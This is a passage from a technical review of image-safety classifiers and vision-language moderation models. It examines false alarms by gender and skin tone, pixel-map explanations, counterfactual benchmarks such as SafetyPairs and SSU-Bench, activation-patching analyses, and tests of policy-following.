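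Some of the difference may come from the choice of photographs. The gap for LAION's detector was much smaller on MSCOCO, where it flagged 5.1 percent of the images of women and 0.8 percent of those of men. Stable Diffusion's filter treated the two alike on that dataset. Web images of women may show swimwear or close-ups more often than those of men. Leu and colleagues also counted every GCC image as harmless, although they mention that some had "a more sexually explicit tone". To isolate the effect of gender, they would have needed photographs of women and men with similar clothing, poses and framing.

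The results for skin tone are less certain. All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often in both collections, but GCC had only 1,048 images of people with darker skin, so a rate of 0.1 percent is about one image. The audit also reports gender and skin tone separately, so a larger share of women among the lighter-skinned people could account for part of the difference.

Younger people were generally flagged more often, but not consistently. LAION's detector flagged people aged 15 to 29 about ten times as often as children. Many of the flagged children were babies without clothes or in diapers, which suggests that bare skin contributed to the flags, as it did in the skin-counting filter of 1996.

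### What the pixel maps showed

To see what had triggered the false alarms, Leu and colleagues used two methods to make pixel maps, which color each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the score.

Grad-CAM, which they applied to the five-label network, looks inside a CNN. The last layer of filters produces a set of small grids, each of which records where in the image one feature appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the "porn" score would rise if each feature became slightly stronger, and uses the answer as that feature's weight. The map's value at a given place is

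value = sum over all features of (weight × strength of the feature at that place)

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero and stretches the grid to the size of the image.

The researchers applied RISE, which needs no access to a model's internals, to the two filters that use CLIP. RISE covers random parts of the image, records the filter's score, and repeats this many times. A pixel's importance is the average score over the trials in which it was visible. Suppose a filter flags a photograph of a woman eating a sausage. If the score averages 0.7 when her face is visible and 0.6 when the sausage is visible, the face will be brighter on the importance map.

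The maps for the five-label network highlighted mouths and faces in pictures of people eating, as well as hands and women's faces. For LAION's detector, they highlighted the face in almost every picture. In one, they highlighted a woman's face even though the man beside her had far more bare skin. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged sausages, bananas and donuts, and the maps highlighted the food or the hole in the donut. The other two filters didn't flag the pictures that showed only food. Leu and colleagues suspect that some of the sensitive terms in Stable Diffusion's filter have embeddings close to those of similarly shaped food.

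The donut is a convincing example of a look-alike, because the picture contains hardly anything else that could explain the flag. The maps of faces are harder to interpret. A bright patch on a woman's face shows where the score came from but not which property of the face raised it. It could have been her sex, makeup, skin or expression, or how close the camera was.

The methods can also mislead about which part of an image affected the score. RISE tests a model on partly covered images, which are unlike anything in its training data, so some of the change in score may come from the covering itself. If two things in a picture would each trigger the filter on its own, covering one barely changes the score, so both can look unimportant. Grad-CAM's grid is so coarse that a single cell may cover both a mouth and the food in front of it.

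Another weakness is that Leu and colleagues show maps for selected false alarms, not for similar pictures that the filters passed. If LAION's detector also responds mainly to the face in photographs of women that it scores as safe, the face alone doesn't explain why it flagged the others. A more informative test would change only the face, for example by replacing a woman's with a man's, and compare the two scores.

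### Newer systems

Nobody appears to have repeated Riccio and colleagues' test on current VLMs, but some recent audits of moderation systems include art.

Singh and colleagues had people check 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled in 2025. The reviewers judged all 111 posts labeled "porn" to be unsafe, along with 94 percent of those labeled "nudity", 86 percent of those labeled "sexual" and 80 percent of those labeled "graphic-media". The wrongly labeled posts included body art that resembled self-harm, film stills that looked like real gore, and album covers that weren't meant to be sexual.

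These high rates could include wrong labels, because the reviewers counted a label as correct if the post deserved any label at all. A drawn nude labeled "porn", for example, would not count as an error. In its report for 2024, Bluesky said it had used the "sexual-figurative" label mostly when users appealed because its software had misclassified their art. In 2025, this label took a median of 10.8 days to appear, compared with 5.5 seconds for "porn". A drawing that the software first labels "porn" may therefore stay hidden for more than a week before someone corrects the label.

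VLMs also differ in how they classify sexual art. Majumdar and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 4 often labeled images "sexual-figurative" or "sexual" when Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labeled them "porn", although both used the same written policy. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and preferred Gemma's label for 89 percent of the images it had labeled "sexual", but only 62 percent of those it had labeled "sexual-figurative", so people may find drawings harder to categorize too.

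The general-purpose models flagged fewer harmless posts than Llama Guard 4, a specialized safety model. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1,000 posts from news organizations, universities and similar accounts, and their annotators found none unsafe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3 percent of these posts under its own policy and 4.5 percent under Bluesky's. The general-purpose model from which Meta developed it flagged 2.0 percent, and Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 flagged none. The posts contain text as well as images, so the text may have caused some of Llama Guard's false alarms.

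Two smaller studies describe how such systems hinder people who work with art. *Speaking images* (2025) used a VLM to write first-person descriptions of artworks and had trouble with a photograph by Mario Dondero titled after the artist Alberto Burri. The study discusses Llama Guard 3 Vision, which treats naming a real person in a picture as unsafe, and concludes that the safeguard did not account for the request's artistic and historical purpose. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), queer artists reported that moderation in GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 limited how they could depict queer bodies, sex and politics. Such generators can also refuse a request because of its wording, before generating an image, so the artists' experience doesn't show that an image classifier misjudged a picture.

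## When a model errs, did it fail to see the harm or fail to judge it?

A classifier that labels a picture of a man strangling a woman as safe may have missed that his hands are on her throat, or it may have detected them there and still labeled the picture safe. In the first case it needs a better image encoder, and in the second it needs better training in what its policy forbids. If a classifier returns only a score, researchers have to infer which failure occurred. A vision-language model (VLM) also answers questions, so they can ask it where the man's hands are and compare the answer with its label.

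### Pairs that differ in one detail

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, used an image editor to make 1,510 counterfactual pairs. They started with unsafe images from the LlavaGuard dataset, which come with a policy and a written reason why each image violates it. The process has four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes the image and writes a short instruction for removing the harm, such as taking away a weapon.
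2. An image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, carries out the instruction four times, with a different random start each time.
3. GPT-4o answers about five yes-or-no questions on each result. Some check that the harm is gone, others that the rest of the picture is unchanged. In one case, the editor had also altered the look of a flag, so the check rejected the image.
4. The researchers inspect the images that pass.

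Of every 100 edits, 72 failed the automatic check, and the researchers rejected about 6 of the other 28. They only made unsafe images safe, partly because the results looked more realistic than when they made safe images unsafe. An unsafe image usually has one harmful feature that an editor can remove.

Helbling and colleagues then gave eight VLMs one image at a time, together with the policy, and asked for a verdict. They also tested the models on ordinary LlavaGuard images. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns can be calculated from the others because half of the images in each set are safe.

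| Model | Correct, ordinary images | Correct, pairs | Unsafe flagged, ordinary | Unsafe flagged, pairs | Safe flagged, ordinary | Safe flagged, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.3% | 73.0% | 70% | 64% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 72.9% | 69.9% | 67% | 62% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 63.1% | 46% | 39% | 10% | 13% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.3% | 67.1% | 51% | 44% | 17% | 9% |
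| InternVL3 (14B) | 62.5% | 57.9% | 32% | 21% | 7% | 5% |

No model exceeded 76 percent accuracy on either set. The models most often erred by calling both images of a pair safe, less often by calling both unsafe, and least often by getting both wrong. GPT-4o flagged only 39 percent of the unsafe images, so it separated at most 39 percent of the pairs. Because it also raised false alarms, the figure could be as low as 26 percent, compared with 25 percent for random answers.

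Accuracy was lower on the pairs than on the full dataset, more likely because the pairs contain harder unsafe images than because the models confused two similar images. The models processed each image separately, and the unsafe image in each pair is an unedited picture from LlavaGuard. In the table, accuracy fell mainly because the models missed more unsafe images, and they rarely flagged more of the edited, safe ones. If an editor can make a picture safe with one small change, the harm probably lies in a detail, and these models were worse at detecting such harm.

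Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. When the researchers varied it for four of the models, the pairs were generally still harder than the ordinary images.

The pairs have a weakness as a sensitivity test because only the safe images went through the editor. A classifier trained on such pairs could learn to detect traces of the editor. The VLMs showed little sign of doing this, since they separated the pairs poorly.

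Helbling and colleagues also used the pairs for training. They fitted a simple final layer to the embeddings of CLIP, DINOv2 and two other encoders, using 2 to 32 examples of each class. Adding the edited, safe versions of the unsafe images improved F1 on other LlavaGuard images. With so few examples, a classifier can easily learn the wrong feature, such as darkness if all the stabbings take place at night. Adding an image of the same dark street without the knife rules out that shortcut. Detecting traces of editing would not have helped on the test images, which were unedited, but some of the gain may have come from the larger training set.

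### Images that CLIP confuses

Some failures to see may start in the image encoder. Researchers often measure how alike two embeddings *a* and *b* are with cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The fraction is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

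Helbling and colleagues measured the similarity between image embeddings from LLaVA 1.5's encoder, which comes from CLIP. The two images of a counterfactual pair were more similar, on average, than an ordinary LlavaGuard image and its closest match with the opposite label. LLaVA also made more errors on pairs with higher similarity. This fits the idea that the encoder loses the decisive detail, but it doesn't prove it, because a smaller edit that leaves the embeddings more alike probably also makes the harm smaller and easier for the rest of the model to overlook. The researchers showed the link between similarity and errors only for LLaVA 1.5, an old model.

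In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for images that CLIP's image encoder confuses. They looked for pairs of photographs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. For 150 such pairs, they identified the difference themselves and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25 percent.

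People answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly. Of the VLMs tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance on pairs, and GPT-4V still scored more than 50 points below people.

The researchers sorted the differences into nine types and tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of each type. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two types, color and the state of an object. The ten models got between 7 and 33 percent of the pairs right on position and relation, the type that includes the difference between hands on a chest and hands on a throat. The types that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP's encoder, with a correlation above 0.7 for both.

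CLIP may have this weakness because it learns from captions, which rarely mention details such as which way a dog is facing. When Tong and colleagues replaced some of LLaVA's input from CLIP with input from DINOv2, the model became better at answering questions about visual details but worse at following instructions.

These pairs show that CLIP has blind spots, but not how often they matter, because the researchers chose images that CLIP confuses. Newer models also do much better. On the version of the test for CLIP-type models, OpenAI's original CLIP matched about 19 percent of the pairs correctly. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 reached 68 percent.

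In early 2026, VLMs were still worse than people at detecting small visual differences. On *OddGridBench* (2026), which tests this ability, the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 68 percent, while people scored 87 percent. Differences in rotation and position were especially hard. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so size alone doesn't determine performance.

### Who does what to whom

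Even a model that detects both people and the hands may not connect them correctly. Human viewers can tell who is acting on whom after seeing a photograph for 37 milliseconds. Winoground is a standard test of this kind of understanding in models. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a man pushes a woman" and "a woman pushes a man". The model scores how well each caption matches each image.

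The usual measure is the group score. A model passes an item only if it scores each image higher with its own caption than with the other caption, and each caption higher with its own image than with the other image. A model that assigns random scores passes one item in six on average.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this measure underestimates models. Suppose a model produces these scores:

| | "A man pushes a woman" | "A woman pushes a man" |
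|---|---|---|
| Image of the man pushing | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Image of the woman pushing | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The model gives the correct caption the higher score for both images, but it fails the item because the second caption scores higher with the wrong image. Perhaps the first image shows the two people more clearly, which raises its score with any caption about pushing. Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the total scores of the two possible matchings instead. The correct matching adds up to 0.57 and the wrong one to 0.55, so the model passes. A model that guesses at random passes half of all items under this rule.

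The next table gives results under both rules. The results for CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, come from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025). The results for SigLIP and GPT-4.1 come from Zhu and colleagues.

| | Group score | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP | 8.8% | |
| SigLIP | 10.3% | 67% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 13.3% | |
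| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |
| People | 85.5% | |

Under the strict rule, all three CLIP-type models did worse than guessing. SigLIP scored 67 percent under the other rule, so its embeddings contain a little information about roles.

The strict rule is more relevant to safety classifiers. The sum rule lets a model use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, but a classifier judges one image at a time. In the example, the wrong image scores 0.29 for "a woman pushes a man" and the right one scores 0.27, so a filter that flags every image above some threshold could not flag the right image without also flagging the wrong one. Stable Diffusion's filter, which compares images with a list of terms, would have the same problem with any harm that depends on roles.

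ARO, another test of relations, pairs each image with a correct caption and one that swaps the roles. A model can pass some items without using the image, because a caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" is implausible by itself. A moderation model that relies on what usually happens could misclassify a strangling on a beach as a rescue, because rescues are more common there.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models are probably better at relations. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 80 percent of questions about relations and 60 percent of those about actions and interactions. The best model scored 90 percent on actions. But every score in these two categories is a multiple of 10, which suggests that each has about ten questions, so the exact ranking of models is unreliable.

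### Recognizing a concept without calling it unsafe

Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, tested recognition and judgment separately. Their dataset, UnsafeConcepts, contains 1,567 images of 75 concepts, such as swastikas, assaults and sexual harassment. They asked eight VLMs three kinds of question:

- Recognition: what does this image show? The model chose from four unsafe concepts, one of them correct.
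- Judgment of the image: is it safe for viewing on social media? The researchers also used four similar questions.
- Judgment of the concept in words: if an image shows this concept, is it safe for viewing on social media? The model received a blank image with the question.

Asked to pick the concept shown in an image from a set of options, five of the eight models were right 90 to 97 percent of the time. The other three scored between 45 and 61 percent, apparently because the wrong options distracted them. The models called 14 to 70 percent of the images unsafe, but 81 to 95 percent of the same concepts unsafe when these were presented in words. LLaVA-7B, for example, recognized 93 percent of the pictured concepts and called almost 95 percent of them unsafe in words, but called only 37 percent of the images unsafe.

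This may not be the pure failure of judgment it appears to be, because the recognition test was easy. The three wrong options came from other categories of harm, so a model could often find the right one from a general impression of the picture. The researchers also treated refusals differently in the two tests. They left out the third of recognition answers that were refusals or named no option, but counted refusals in the judgment test as "unsafe".

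The recognition question mentions the harmful concept, but the judgment question doesn't. One image of cyberbullying shows a person at a laptop with the words "You Loser". When the researchers asked LLaVA whether the image was safe, its answer focused on the person and the laptop and didn't mention the insult. The error apparently didn't come from judging the insult acceptable.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether adding a specific use to the question changed the model's answers. LLaVA-7B called 37 percent of the images unsafe when asked the general question. The share rose to 95 percent when the question described a harmful use, such as posting an extremist symbol to promote a movement, and to 74 percent when it described an acceptable use, such as showing the symbol in a historical documentary. If the model had weighed the use against the image, the acceptable use should have lowered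 the share. The model may have been reacting to words such as "extremist" in the question.

The researchers then trained LLaVA-7B to judge images better. The model answered safety questions about images from the dataset, a second program checked each answer against the label, and training rewarded correct and informative answers. Accuracy on unsafe test images rose from 51 to 88 percent, while accuracy on safe ones fell only from 96 to 92 percent. This large gain suggests the model could already detect most of what it needed. However, the safe images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, which differ from the unsafe ones in many ways besides safety. On SMID, a set of real images on moral themes, accuracy rose only from 67 to 72 percent.

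### Classifying the parts correctly

Some harm appears only when an image and a text are combined. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the message "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither is alarming by itself, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. The benchmark contains 8,187 real images, each paired with a text. Human annotators labeled each image, text and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that mentions a harmful subject without promoting it, as in a history lesson.

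Models gave the correct label about 90 percent of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but 20 to 55 percent of the time when a safe image and safe text combined into something unsafe.

When models misclassified a combination of image and text, Palaskar and colleagues also checked how they had classified each part separately. In 34 percent of these errors, the model had classified both parts correctly. The researchers conclude that the image encoder can't have caused these errors and that the models fail to combine what they recognize in each part.

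This conclusion goes too far, because a model can classify the rooftop photograph as safe without detecting the height, the edge or even the roof. A model that labeled everything safe would get both parts of this example right and the combination wrong, and the analysis would count it as having understood both parts. The 34 percent therefore probably includes some failures to see.

Some models did better when told to reason in steps, first describing the image, then summarizing the text, considering the two together and finally applying the policy. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 45.8 to 54.4 percent, and a small Qwen model gained about as much. The stronger models, including Gemini 2.5, barely changed or got slightly worse. GPT-4o may have overlooked details that it had to mention when describing the image, while the stronger models' errors may have had other causes.

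The models also relied more on the text than on the image. Their verdicts on the two combined agreed more with their verdicts on the text alone than with those on the image alone.

### A hazard in the picture and a question about it

To find out whether a model has seen a hazard, researchers have to ask about the hazard itself. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* with SSU-Bench, a set of 60 image pairs. Both images in a pair come with the same request, and a small edit to one image makes the request dangerous. In one pair, the request is "Can I cross now?" and the edit turns a traffic light red. Other edits crack a helmet or put a detergent pod on a child's saucer. The two images are identical outside the edited region, which typically covers less than 3 percent of the picture. Two annotators checked that each image and each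 request was harmless by itself.

Each pair also has a perception question, such as "Is the traffic light red?" The table shows how often, out of 60 pairs, three VLMs answered this question correctly and gave the correct safety verdict.

| | Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | InternVL3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception question right for both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety verdict right for both images | 28 | 15 | 23 |
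| Unsafe image judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Unsafe image judged safe, but perception question right | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe image judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

The models missed 78 hazards, but in 61 of these cases they answered the perception question about the unsafe image correctly. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, because a yes-or-no question gives a model an even chance of being right. If the models guessed whenever they hadn't seen the hazard, they saw about 44 of the 78 and guessed correctly on half of the other 34. Even this cautious estimate means they saw the hazard in more than half of the cases. Only one pair showed the reverse, with two correct verdicts but not two correct perception answers.

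Two newer models had the same problem. Gemma 4 answered the perception question correctly for 25 of the 32 unsafe images it had judged safe, and Meta's Muse Glimmer did so for 22 of its 24.

Unlike the other two models in the table, Gemma 3 had false alarms as its more common error. It also called 23 of the 60 unsafe images unsafe when it received no request, compared with 5 and 4 for the other models. Some of its correct verdicts may therefore be reactions to an alarming object rather than to what the user wanted to do.

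### Following a verdict through the network

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then looked inside the models to find where the hazards were lost. A VLM treats an image and a request as one sequence of positions, each standing for an image patch or a piece of text. At each of its dozens of layers, the network holds a list of numbers for every position. A mechanism called attention lets positions take in information from earlier ones, with weights that determine how much each one contributes.

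The researchers used a method called activation patching. They run the model on the safe image and save all the lists of numbers. Then they run it on the unsafe image, but at one layer they replace the numbers at certain positions with the saved ones and let the later layers finish as usual. If the verdict changes to "safe", the replaced numbers carried the information that the verdict depends on. The measure is

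recovery = (*P*(patched) − *P*(unsafe)) / (*P*(safe) − *P*(unsafe))

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "safe". Suppose it is 0.9 for the green light and 0.1 for the red one. If patching raises the second figure to 0.5, recovery is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

In pairs that the models judged correctly, the verdict formed in three stages:

- In the early layers, the information is mainly in the edited region. Patching it gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model. Patching the same number of random image positions gave at most 0.02.
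- In the middle layers, the information is in the text that follows the image. This text is the same for both images, so its numbers can differ only because of what it has taken in from the image. Recovery peaked at 0.59 to 0.94.
- In the later layers, the information is at the last position, from which the model produces its answer. Patching this position did almost nothing up to a certain layer and restored nearly the whole "safe" verdict after it. The change came at layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma 3.

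The last position gets its information about the image almost entirely through the text. When the researchers blocked the direct path from the image to that position, at least 92 percent of the difference between the two verdicts remained.

They then examined 59 pairs in which a model had judged both images safe even though it had recognized the hazard when asked. The hazard changed the model's internal values for the edited region as much as it did in correctly judged pairs, so the image encoder did not cause the errors. But the values for the text changed only 9 to 20 percent as much as in correctly judged pairs when the question was about safety, compared with 75 to 85 percent as much when it was about the hazard itself. Attention from the text to the edited region was also weaker in the missed cases.

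"Failed to judge" is therefore a slightly misleading description of these errors. Information about the detergent pod barely reached the part of the network that forms the verdict, so the model didn't compare the pod with a rule and find it acceptable. A question about the pod gets that information there, but a general question about safety often does not. LLaVA's answer about the bullying picture may have had a similar cause.

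If this diagnosis is right, increasing the model's attention to the hazard should correct some errors. The researchers estimated how strongly each image position would push the text toward "unsafe". They then multiplied the attention weights of the top 10 percent of positions by 32, up to roughly the layer where the verdict reaches the last position. The method required no new training and did not use the location of the edit. They chose the settings on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half.

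The change recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards. Across all three models, the number of pairs with both verdicts correct rose from 66 to 93 out of 180. A pair counts only if both the safe and the unsafe image get the right verdict, so making the models more suspicious would not have achieved this. None of the alternatives tested, including a shifted threshold, got more than 78 pairs right or recovered more than 18 hazards. Without further adjustment, the method also improved all three models on another benchmark, in one case from 72 to 187 correct pairs out of 600.

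The model may have missed the 27 hazards that the change did not recover for other reasons. Some of these misses could be real errors of judgment, in which the information arrives but the model hasn't learned that, say, a cracked helmet is unsafe to wear. The method also requires access to a model's attention weights, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial models such as GPT-6.

### From requests to images alone

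SSU-Bench tests a different task from moderation. Its images are harmless by themselves, and the verdict depends on what the user wants to do, whereas a moderator usually has to decide whether the image itself breaks a rule. None of its pairs tests whether a model can distinguish a stabbing from a harmless use of a knife. VLSU also tests combinations of images and text, while SafetyPairs tests images alone but has no perception questions. UnsafeConcepts comes closest to separating failures to see harm from failures to judge it in moderation, but its recognition test is easy and the models it tests are older.

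The result may carry over to image moderation. The perception questions went through the same three stages as the safety verdicts, so the route from image to text to answer doesn't seem specific to requests. A VLM that moderates images also receives text, which contains the policy and the instruction to apply it. If that text follows the image and too little information from a small region reaches it, the model could overlook a knife that it would recognize if asked. Classifiers that put a small network on top of CLIP can't fail in this way, because they use only CLIP's embedding and don't pass the information through text.

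## What would a classifier that judges by meaning need, and how should it be tested?

To make classifiers judge more by meaning, developers have trained them on more kinds of picture, given them a written policy to apply, or had one program describe the scene and another judge the description. Each approach has raised scores on some benchmark. But few benchmarks include the same scenes in different media, so the scores rarely show whether the classifier would recognize a stabbing in a charcoal drawing.

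### Training on generated images as well as photographs

After testing existing classifiers on *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues used its images to build a new classifier, PerspectiveVision. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80 percent of the images, about half of them AI-generated, and kept the rest for testing. Each training prompt listed categories of harm in random order, with some irrelevant ones left out. For some unsafe images, the prompt listed only categories that did not apply, so the correct answer was "safe". This meant the model had to use the list instead of memorizing which images were unsafe.

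The researchers also trained two simpler classifiers on CLIP's embeddings with the same images. One adds a final layer for each category. The other, prompt learning, fits embeddings that represent "safe" and "unsafe", much as Q16 does. The table shows F1 scores on the held-out part of *UnsafeBench* and on five outside collections.

| Test images | Final layer on CLIP | Prompt learning on CLIP | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V |
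|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, held-out part | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| SMID (real) | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's collection (generated) | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's collection | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behavior | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |

Qu and colleagues report that PerspectiveVision averaged 0.836 on the outside collections and GPT-4V 0.830. The plain means of the scores in the table are 0.815 and 0.789, so Qu and colleagues may have weighted the collections. PerspectiveVision comes first by either calculation, but it leads the runner-up by at most 0.013.

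The final layer on CLIP had the best score on *UnsafeBench* and the worst on four of the five outside collections. A developer who tested only on held-out *UnsafeBench* images would have picked the wrong classifier.

It is unclear whether PerspectiveVision learned concepts that hold across media or just became familiar with more styles. On the only outside collection of generated images, it scored 0.675, well below its 0.844 on *UnsafeBench* and barely above the final layer on CLIP, which had trained on the same pictures. That would fit the second explanation, though the collections also differ in subject and labeling. Most of the generated training images came from a single generator, Stable Diffusion. Qu and colleagues also don't report a version trained without generated images, which would have shown how much those images contributed.

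A better experiment would train two models on harmful and harmless images, one on photographs, oil paintings and cartoons and the other on photographs alone, then test both on charcoal drawings and embroidery. If the first model did better only on oil paintings and cartoons, it would have learned those styles. If it also did better on charcoal drawings, that would suggest it had learned something more general, although the underlying model's training before safety training may have included many charcoal drawings.

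### Teaching a model to follow a written policy

A classifier that recognizes a scene in every medium still needs to know what the policy forbids. Helff and colleagues used 5,466 samples to train and test LlavaGuard, and altered the policy in 2,224 of them. In some, they took an unsafe image and permitted its category, so the correct label changed to "safe". In the others, they permitted up to three unrelated categories and left the label alone. Without samples of the second type, the model could have treated any exemption as a sign that the image was safe.

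On held-out images, the larger LlavaGuard model had a balanced accuracy of 90.8 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for GPT-4o. To measure how well models followed changes in policy, Helff and colleagues computed a policy exception score, the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and the share of exceptions a model got right. LlavaGuard scored 89.9 percent and GPT-4o 77.3 percent.

These scores need a baseline. The right answer to every exception is "safe", so a program that calls everything safe gets all the exceptions right. Its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, which gives a score of

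2 × 1.00 × 0.50 / (1.00 + 0.50) = 0.67

Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 1 percent of the unsafe images and scored 66.9 percent. Another safety model, ImageGuard, had the opposite problem and kept flagging images that the policy now allowed. Its balanced accuracy was 71.0 percent, but its exception score was only 27.0 percent, meaning it got about one exception in six right.

However, permitting a whole category is a crude change. Real policies have narrower exceptions, such as allowing a picture of a wound in a first-aid manual. Helff and colleagues also recommend adding synthetic images to the training and test data.

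### Breaking rules into questions

Complicated rules may be easier to apply one condition at a time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, present CLUE, a method from Meta that requires no safety training. A language model rewrites vague rules to make them more objective, then splits each one into preconditions. A rule against bloody injuries that seem likely to cause death, for instance, becomes:

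- people or animals are visible
- a body has visible, bloody injuries
- the injuries seem to cause imminent death

An image breaks the rule only if all three are true. CLIP first discards rules that seem irrelevant to the image, and a VLM answers a yes-or-no question about each remaining precondition. Its score is

score = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each answer.

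These scores can reflect associations instead of what the picture shows. One VLM wrongly classified an animal's throat as slit, apparently because there was blood on the ground and on the animal's legs. CLUE therefore repeats the question without the image, and sometimes with only the main object removed from the image. If removing the animal barely lowers the score, the surroundings must have produced the "yes".

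Wang and colleagues tested CLUE on about 1,400 generated images. Half broke one of 14 rules, and the rest nearly did. With a VLM of 76 billion parameters, CLUE was 94.8 percent accurate, compared with 85.5 percent when the same model received all the rules in one question. With an 8-billion-parameter model, CLUE raised accuracy from 65.9 to 87.4 percent. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 82.7 percent without the preconditions and to 66.6 percent without the corrected yes-or-no scores, so correcting for associations helped far more than splitting the rules.

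Rewriting the rules also had a large effect, but it is harder to call this an improvement. One rule forbade showing people in swimwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way", and the new version forbids an angle of more than 90 degrees. Accuracy rose from 74 to 98 percent, with separate test images for each version. Both figures measure agreement with the rule as written, and the new rule would flag a gymnast stretching beside a pool. The old rule was vague, but it referred to what its writers presumably cared about. An angle, like a share of skin-colored pixels, is easy to check but can be a poor substitute for harmful meaning.

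### Changing the policy while the image stays the same

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether a model uses the policy it receives. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduces SafeEditBench, which has 128 images, including 62 pairs in which an image editor removed the harmful content from one version. People labeled the images under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even kissing.

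Training on one policy often made models worse at others. A model fine-tuned on the loosest policy classified every image as safe, so it scored 100 percent on that policy and 0 on the other four. QwenGuard, a specialized model, scored 84.6 percent on LlavaGuard's own test but averaged 32.8 percent across the five policies here. An ordinary VLM without safety training averaged 48.7 percent, and the researchers' best model scored less than a point higher.

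The scores are F1 for every policy except the loosest, so they depend on how many images each policy forbids. Under the strictest policy, 59 percent of the images are unsafe, and a program that flagged every image would have an F1 of 0.74. The highest score in the main comparison was 0.734. The model with that score also flagged every image under the loosest policy, so it probably made little use of the strict policy's text. A paired measure avoids this problem.

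*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure in PolicyShiftBench, which has 2,000 cases based on 265 images and 28 policies. Nearly every image is safe in some cases and unsafe in others. The Policy Shift Score pairs cases that share an image and a type of harm but have opposite labels, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. A model that ignores the policy scores 0, and random answers score 25 percent.

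| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. The specialized models at the top of the table seem to apply one learned idea of what is unsafe, regardless of the policy.

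Song and colleagues trained a model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs that matched one image with two policies, one allowing it and one forbidding it. Training penalized the model unless it gave a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the stricter policy. Without this penalty, F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2 percent. The model was 86 percent accurate on policies it had trained on and 70 percent on new ones, while people scored 88 and 90 percent. The model had therefore partly learned the particular policies it trained on.

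PolicyShiftBench also treats art sensibly. Its labels start from facts about an image, such as whether it shows real graphic violence, fictional graphic violence or a recognized work of art. Each policy is a rule that combines these facts. The social media policy allows nudity in art and violence in films or games, but the strict family policy prohibits the nudity and the school policy prohibits the violence. A classifier that followed such rules would recognize that an image is a painting, but would change its verdict on that basis only where the policy required it.

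Three VLMs determined the facts by majority vote, answering about 53 questions per image. All three agreed 97.5 percent of the time, but many of those answers were easy because most of the features are plainly absent from any given picture. Human auditors judged 95 percent of a sample to be of acceptable quality. Neither benchmark reports separate results for drawings, so a model could do well on both and still fail to recognize a drawn knife.

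### Judging from a description

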